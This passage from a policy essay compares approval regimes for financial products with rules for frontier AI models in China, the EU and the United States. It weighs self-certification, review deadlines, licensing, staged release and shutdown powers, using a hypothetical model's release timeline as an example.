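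A technical standard from 2024 lists 31 risks to test for, ranging from inciting subversion of the state to discrimination, breaches of privacy and unreliable answers. The provider must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions that it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of another set that it ought to answer. The 5% limit prevents a company from passing with a model that refuses everything. A national standard with similar requirements took effect in November 2025.

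With these numbers, a Chinese developer has a published threshold to meet, which Anthropic lacked in June. But they would be far too lenient for the most serious dangers. A model that answered one forbidden question in 20 could pass, which may be tolerable for a rude answer but not for instructions on making a biological weapon. The standard also leaves much to officials' judgement, because one of its tests is whether content violates "core socialist values".

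Providers had completed 302 filings by the end of 2024 and more than 700 by the end of 2025. That is more than one a day in 2025, so a state can review AI services in large numbers if the tests are fairly standard and the companies do most of the work. But the regulator does not publish the number of refusals and, as with the futures contracts that the CFTC approved, it is hard to judge how strict a reviewer is from the number of approvals alone.

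The Interim Measures set no deadline for the regulator's review, and providers have commonly needed several months to complete it. Providers building apps on a model that has already passed review can usually complete a lighter registration with local officials, so new models take the longest. Chinese law lets companies challenge official decisions in court, but a company has good reason not to sue a regulator whose consent it will need for its next model.

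Since 1 January 2026, China's amended Cybersecurity Law has mentioned AI explicitly. The new article supports AI research and calls for better monitoring of risks, but it left the filing system in place. That system has a large gap because it governs services offered to people in China and does not clearly cover a company that publishes a model's weights for anyone in the world to download. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 to the rest of the world this way.

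### The EU's power to withdraw a model

The EU's AI Act lets developers release general-purpose models without prior approval but places duties on them. The heaviest duties apply to developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause serious harm across the Union. The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. This is a tenth of the earlier American federal threshold given by De Mooy, so the European rules can cover considerably smaller models.

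A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. It can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite the computation used, and the Commission can classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. The developer of a model with systemic risk must test it, including by trying to make it misbehave, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Developers of open-weight models are exempt from some of the Act's paperwork unless the model poses systemic risk.

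Most of the leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have signed a code of practice that explains how to meet these duties, but Meta refused. Under the code, a developer normally sends the Commission's AI Office a report on the model's risks by the time of release. The Office does not have to agree with the report before the model goes on sale. The arrangement therefore resembles self-certification, though the report is much longer than the filing an American exchange submits for a new contract.

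The Commission can demand documents and require access to the model to run its own evaluation. If the evaluation raises serious and substantiated concerns about systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk. It can also require the developer to restrict the model, withdraw it from the European market or recall it. A developer that disobeys faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must share its preliminary findings and hear the developer's reply, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the penalty.

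The duties began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them with fines until 2 August 2026. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. By early December 2026, the Commission had held its full powers for only four months, so it is too soon to tell whether it would withdraw a leading model that millions of Europeans use.

### Discretion, speed and enforcement

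American officials had the most discretion. They could choose which company to act against and which law to use, and they negotiated the terms of release in private. Officials can keep this kind of power even under written rules. China's regulator applies a vague political standard and has no deadline, so it can hold up a service without formally refusing it. The EU limits its officials more tightly, because the Commission has to justify its concerns and defend any fine in court. These requirements would also slow the Commission down in an emergency.

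The main advantage of the American approach was speed. The government stopped Fable 5 three days after its release, without a new law or a new agency. If the Commission had the same concern and needed a month each to obtain documents, test the model and discuss remedies with the developer, it would take about 90 days to reach a decision. Anthropic has replaced its leading model roughly every 75 days. But a government that acts within three days has little time to check whether it is right. If Anthropic's comparison with other models was correct, a few days of testing before the letter would have shown that the jailbreak added almost nothing to what attackers could already do.

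China's reviews take longer, but they happen before anyone relies on the service.

All three governments need some leverage over the developer. The American order worked because Anthropic kept the weights on its own servers and could be prosecuted in the United States. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove notes that an open conflict with the government could have interfered with the sale. The EU has less leverage over a foreign company, but access to the European market is valuable and the fines are large. A fine of 3% of annual revenue would be $1.5 billion for a developer with revenue of $50 billion.

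A government loses most of this control once a developer publishes a model's weights. The Commission could still order the developer to stop distributing the model in Europe, and the Commerce Department could forbid an American developer from publishing its next model.

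## What carries over from finance to AI, and where the comparison fails

Carpenter and Ezell ask what conditions an approval rule needs to work and whether frontier AI meets them. They define approval regulation as an agency's combined powers to make a firm test its product and to use the results to decide whether the firm may go ahead. Each power strengthens the other, because a firm that needs the agency's consent will run the tests the agency wants.

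A firm that expects to seek approval for more products also has a reason to behave well. Drug companies earn most from their newest drugs, so they want to stay on good terms with the FDA. A developer that releases a new model about every 75 days probably has an even stronger reason. A start-up that plans to publish one model's weights and then move on has much less to lose.

### What an approval agency needs

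An agency has to know what counts as one product and which company is responsible for it. It needs tests that measure the risk, and it must be able to check whether the company ran them. It must also be hard to develop or sell the product in secret. Drugs meet these conditions partly because of institutions outside the FDA. For example, doctors control prescriptions, and insurers usually pay only for listed medicines.

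Carpenter and Ezell find that AI meets these conditions much less well. For example, it is unclear when an altered model needs fresh approval. An earlier draft, *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Carpenter, 2024), explains why this is hard to fix. If a product is defined too broadly, officials have to spread their attention over too many models and may miss a dangerous one, but if it is defined too narrowly, a dangerous model may escape review.

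Altering models also makes evidence harder to combine. Researchers can pool results from 10,000 patients who take the same drug, but when 10,000 customers use different versions of a model, a fault in one version may provide little evidence about the others.

The harm is also deeply uncertain. The economist Frank Knight described uncertainty in which people can list the possible events but not their probabilities. With AI, the list is probably incomplete too. Carpenter and Ezell compare red-teaming to stress tests, in which regulators ask whether a bank would survive an imagined slump. Regulators ran stress tests before 2008 but did not imagine a severe enough fall in house prices, and red-teamers can likewise fail to imagine severe enough harms.

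A country's weak rules on medicines mostly endanger its own patients, but an AI model developed under weak rules could harm people anywhere. Carpenter and Ezell therefore think common international rules matter far more for AI than for medicine.

### Why they would keep the option open

Carpenter and Ezell point out that drug regulation also began without these conditions. The 1906 drug law let the federal government remove products from the market but not require approval before sale. Approval came later, as scientists developed better ways to test drugs. Countries also don't always compete to have the weakest rules. European drug rules were once looser than American ones, but Europe moved towards the American standard, and many observers now consider its rules stricter.

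Lighter rules could give officials the experience they would need to run an approval system. If developers had to register models and report incidents, officials could learn which failures are common and which tests predict them. Carpenter suggests that jailbreaks might then serve as an early indicator of worse harm, much as cancer researchers use tumour shrinkage as an early sign of whether patients will live longer.

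He also thinks AI rules would be easier to reverse than drug rules, because companies, laboratories and professions have not yet organised themselves around them, though he warns against taking this for granted. The history of futures regulation supports him, since Congress ended prior approval of futures contracts after 26 years. But Congress acted under pressure from the exchanges, so a rule that is easy to reverse may not last even if it works. Carpenter and Ezell also acknowledge that learning by experience is a poor plan if the first serious failure is a catastrophe.

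### Financial products and frontier models compared

Carpenter draws one direct comparison with finance, and it counts against approval for AI. He knows of no financial regulator that requires a stress test before a firm releases a product. Regulators stress-test banks, and when they approve products, as the SEC did with bitcoin funds, they assess other things. Requiring a frontier model to pass a stress test before release would therefore have no close precedent in finance.

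Carpenter and Ezell discuss altered models, theft and copying, which appear in the next table. The table's other comparisons are inferences from how the two industries work.

| Feature | Financial products | Frontier models | Effect on the case for approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| New products each year | Very many, including private contracts | A few dozen, not counting altered versions | Stronger for AI |
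| Does the product stay fixed? | Its terms mostly do, but its uses change | Developers, customers and other companies change it | Weaker for AI |
| Can anyone test it before sale? | Not in a closed market | Yes, though tests predict harm imperfectly | Stronger for AI |
| One product or many interacting? | Crises come mostly from linked holdings | Either one model or many agents together | Mixed |
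| Can the authorities withdraw it? | They can stop new sales, but old contracts usually remain | Within hours if the developer hosts it, never if people have downloaded it | Mixed |
| Is it dangerous before sale? | Rarely | Yes, through theft, internal use or a test that goes wrong | Weaker, if the rule starts at sale |
| Can people relabel or copy it? | Banks can write similar contracts, but need buyers and courts | Anyone with the weights can copy or alter it | Weaker for AI |
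| Who bears the harm? | Buyers first, then creditors and the public | Often people who never used it | Stronger for AI |

The small number of models is an advantage. If six developers each released a model every 75 days, an agency would have about 30 to review in a year. If each review took 30 days, two or three models would be under review at a time. But if customers made 1,000 fine-tuned versions of each model that each needed approval, the agency would have about 2,500 under review at once. Approval is therefore practical for a developer's main models but not for everything people make from them.

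Allen's catalogue of financial products could help decide which versions of a model need another review. On the CLS Blue Sky Blog, she proposed comparing products by their intended use, the type of investor they target, how they pay out and what they are based on. A catalogue for AI might list a model's dangerous skills, its tools, its safeguards and how people access it. A draft law by Ball already distinguishes between a model that people download and one that a company hosts. With such a catalogue, removing a safeguard would require a new review, but a small change in tone would not.

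If a regulator bans a derivative, people who already own it usually keep their contracts, so the risk may remain for years. But when Anthropic disabled Fable 5, every customer lost it at once. Switching off a hosted model is therefore a stronger measure than a financial ban, but it does more immediate damage if officials are wrong.

Copying weakens an approval requirement more for AI than for finance, because a downloaded model works just as well without legal approval, while a derivative depends on courts to enforce it. Under Omarova's proposal, an unapproved contract would be void, so the party owed money could not force the other to pay. This would deter many buyers even if a bank were willing to break the rule.

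A review of one product can also miss problems that arise when products interact, as both the 2008 crisis and the Hugging Face attack showed. An AI developer can at least run a large group of agents together before release, which nobody can do with a whole financial system, but the test itself can be dangerous.

### Why the hedging test has no counterpart

The agency Posner and Weyl proposed could in principle tell hedgers from gamblers by finding out what each buyer owns. No similar fact separates good uses of AI from bad ones. A question about how a virus spreads may come from a doctor or a terrorist, and the model may give both the same answer.

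Counting users doesn't help much either. Let *b* be the average benefit from an honest user and *H* the average harm from a malicious one. Releasing the model does net good only if the share of malicious users is below:

*b* / (*b* + *H*)

In the earlier example of the farmer and the gamblers, the benefit and the harm were equal, so the threshold was one half. Now suppose an honest user of an AI model gains $1,000 a year.

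| Harm from each malicious user | Largest share of malicious users at which release breaks even |
|---|---|
| $1 million | About one in 1,000 |
| $1 billion | About one in a million |
| $1 trillion | About one in a billion |

A survey could show whether half of a contract's buyers are hedging, but it could not find one malicious user in a million. The answer also depends almost entirely on *H*, which nobody knows.

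*The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), from June, comes closest to a hedging test among the American proposals. It weighs a model's expected benefits against its catastrophic risk, as the FRONTIER Act's verifiers would. This is a sensible aim, but Posner and Weyl could base their estimates on bank reports and surveys, while a verifier would have to guess the most important number.

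One part of Posner and Weyl's idea, the insurable interest, may carry over to cyberattacks, though this extension to AI is not theirs. A developer could let customers use a model's strongest hacking skills only on systems they own or have permission to test. A bank can prove that it owns its network, so this rule would separate many defenders from attackers. The rule would not stop a dishonest employee or a thief with stolen credentials, and it would do little about biological risks, where no owner can give permission.

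### One model under six kinds of rule

Financial regulators' experience suggests six ways to design an AI rule. The scholars who studied the financial rules mostly weren't writing about AI, so applying their findings to AI is again an inference.

Suppose a model is good at finding software flaws. Its developer finishes training it in early January and uses it only internally until 1 March, when the developer starts selling access. In May, a customer connects the model to new hacking tools. In September, the developer publishes the weights.

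### Self-certification and deadlines

Self-certification let American exchanges list futures quickly, but it left officials one working day to find a fault. Under a similar AI rule, a developer would publish a safety report and start selling its model the same day, and officials could suspend the model if the report worried them. This would work if the report revealed the danger and the model did little harm while officials were reading. It would fail if the developer released the model's weights, because a suspension cannot recall downloaded copies. Developers should therefore have to file the report well before they publish weights, even if they can file on the day they start selling access to a hosted model.

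The report must also contain the results of required tests. Omarova explains that under American chemicals law, the Environmental Protection Agency had 90 days to review a new chemical but could demand tests only after showing that the chemical might be dangerous. Companies therefore had a reason not to look for problems, and most new chemicals reached the market without toxicity tests. An AI developer that had to report only the dangers it had found would have the same incentive.

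The June draft is close to self-certification. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that developers would publish a report by the time they release a new or substantially modified model. The FRONTIER Act imposes a similar duty and adds emergency orders. The Senate negotiators' draft would let the government block a release, but the negotiators had published no text by mid-September, as Stan noted.

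The alternative is to make the developer wait, but allow the release if officials miss a deadline. The CFTC's 1997 fast track worked this way, and it suited products that resembled earlier ones. For AI, officials would need the power to block a release and enough time to finish their tests before the deadline. If the tests take 40 days and the deadline is 30, every model will be cleared for release before officials finish testing it.

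Under a 30-day rule, the hypothetical developer would have to submit its model by 30 January to release it on 1 March. Officials could extend the review if they found a specific problem, but the law would need to limit extensions. Omarova proposed 90 days for complex financial products, with up to three extensions of 90 days each. The maximum of 360 days would span nearly five of Anthropic's release cycles.

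Of the 2026 bills, Warner's Secure AI Act comes closest to requiring approval before release, but its 21-day wait ends in advice that the developer may ignore. Omarova considered this kind of review for finance and doubted that it would work. She thought firms might avoid products likely to attract criticism, but without the threat of refusal they would tell officials less, and everyone might ignore warnings while prices were rising. A developer racing its rivals could easily ignore advice too. The June order has the same weakness and is also voluntary.

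### Published standards and firm licences

The SEC's 2025 listing standards replaced a separate decision on each crypto fund with a check for a few features that anyone can observe. A similar standard for AI would have to check for features that closely track danger, and officials would have to change those features as models improve. Neither training computation nor a test of hacking skill fully meets that need, because computation tracks danger poorly and developers may train models for the test.

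Officials could still adopt De Mooy's compromise and publish the skills that trigger a review but not the test itself. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that it is still unclear which models the secret framework covers, who may see it, and whether developers may share covered models with foreign governments. The invented developer therefore could not tell whether to expect a review.

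Of the 2026 bills, Warner's comes closest to setting standards based on capability. Crossing the FRONTIER Act's threshold for training computation triggers duties but does not determine whether a model is safe enough to release.

A published standard would also have to deal with the customer who adds hacking tools in May. Under Ball's draft, anyone who fine-tunes a model or substantially changes its weights becomes the developer of the new model. This makes someone responsible for the new version, but it could also count a hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own records as an AI developer. The definition would not cover the customer's change, because adding the tools changed no weights, although it may have made the model much more dangerous.

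A licence for the firm could cover the period before release, which a rule about release misses. It could require good security and careful testing from January onwards, when the hypothetical model is already in use inside the company and could be stolen. The containment rules that Kelley reported in August, after the Hugging Face attack, would address this period. Licensing the firm also depends less on deciding when a changed model counts as a new one.

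Such supervision takes a lot of work in banking. Carpenter and Ezell report that American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in May 2022, and that regulators collect hundreds or even thousands of figures on each bank every quarter. CAISI's budget of about $15 million would pay for only 75 people at $200,000 each. There are far fewer frontier developers than banks, so the agency would not need thousands of inspectors, but it would need more than it could hire now. It would also have to use its powers, which bank regulators often failed to do before 2008.

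Omarova would consider registering every firm that deals in an approved product, under a system that could range from a simple list of dealers to strict rules on capital and risk management. Congress could use the same idea to start small with AI, first registering frontier developers and then adding duties as officials learn which ones matter.

Among the 2026 bills, the FRONTIER Act comes closest to licensing firms, because its duties depend on the developer's size. But a company would not need permission to enter the business, and officials could not shut the company down by revoking a licence.

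### Staged release and later powers

Omarova would let her commission approve a financial product for a trial with a limited number of buyers. But she noted that a single large trade might do irreversible damage, and that banks design many complex contracts for one customer, so there is no wider market in which to test them. Frontier models suit trials better, because many people use the same hosted model and the developer can watch what happens.

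OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6 was such a trial. According to the Center for American Progress, a think tank, Altman called the government's request for the preview "bad news". The think tank saw the later clearance for a full launch as formalising government approval of releases. The preview gave officials and OpenAI 13 more days to find faults, but it could reveal little about misuse. If the 20 selected companies had 1,000 users each, and one user in a million was malicious, the chance of including at least one malicious user would be 2%. It would be lower if the government had chosen the companies carefully.

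A staged release can therefore show whether a model works badly for ordinary users and give defenders time to fix their software, but it cannot show that the model is safe for everyone. The hypothetical developer will host its model for six months before publishing the weights, which provides a more useful trial, although an unplanned one. By September it will have records of jailbreaks and attempted attacks by the general public. A rule could require this hosting period for any model with dangerous capabilities and make the developer submit the records before publishing the weights. People who need to run the model on their own computers would have to wait six months, and foreign developers could ignore the rule.

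None of the main 2026 bills requires a staged release of this kind. The June order comes closest, since it provides for trusted partners to get a model before the public does.

A trial also needs a firm end date, because companies often put off the work they promise to do after approval. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had completed only 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they had committed to. An AI regulator could avoid this by making temporary permission expire unless the developer supplies the evidence.

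Even a product that doesn't change can need a regulator's attention later. Omarova recounts that in December 1996 the CFTC told the Chicago Board of Trade that the delivery terms of its long-standing corn and soybean futures no longer did enough to prevent manipulation. The exchange changed the terms, and the CFTC approved the new ones in May 1998, 17 months after its warning. At Anthropic's pace, a developer would replace its model about seven times in that time.

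Powers over a released AI model therefore have to work much faster. In the example, officials who learned in May about the customer's new tools could tell the developer to cut off that customer, which would do far less harm than shutting down the model for everyone. The officials would need someone at the developer to notice the problem, a legal standard for acting on it, and a quick way for the customer to appeal.

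The "kill switch" bill from Lieu and Moran is the clearest example of a shutdown power among the 2026 proposals. A shutdown order could work until September, when the developer publishes the weights. After that, officials can warn people and help them protect their systems, but they can no longer control the model itself.
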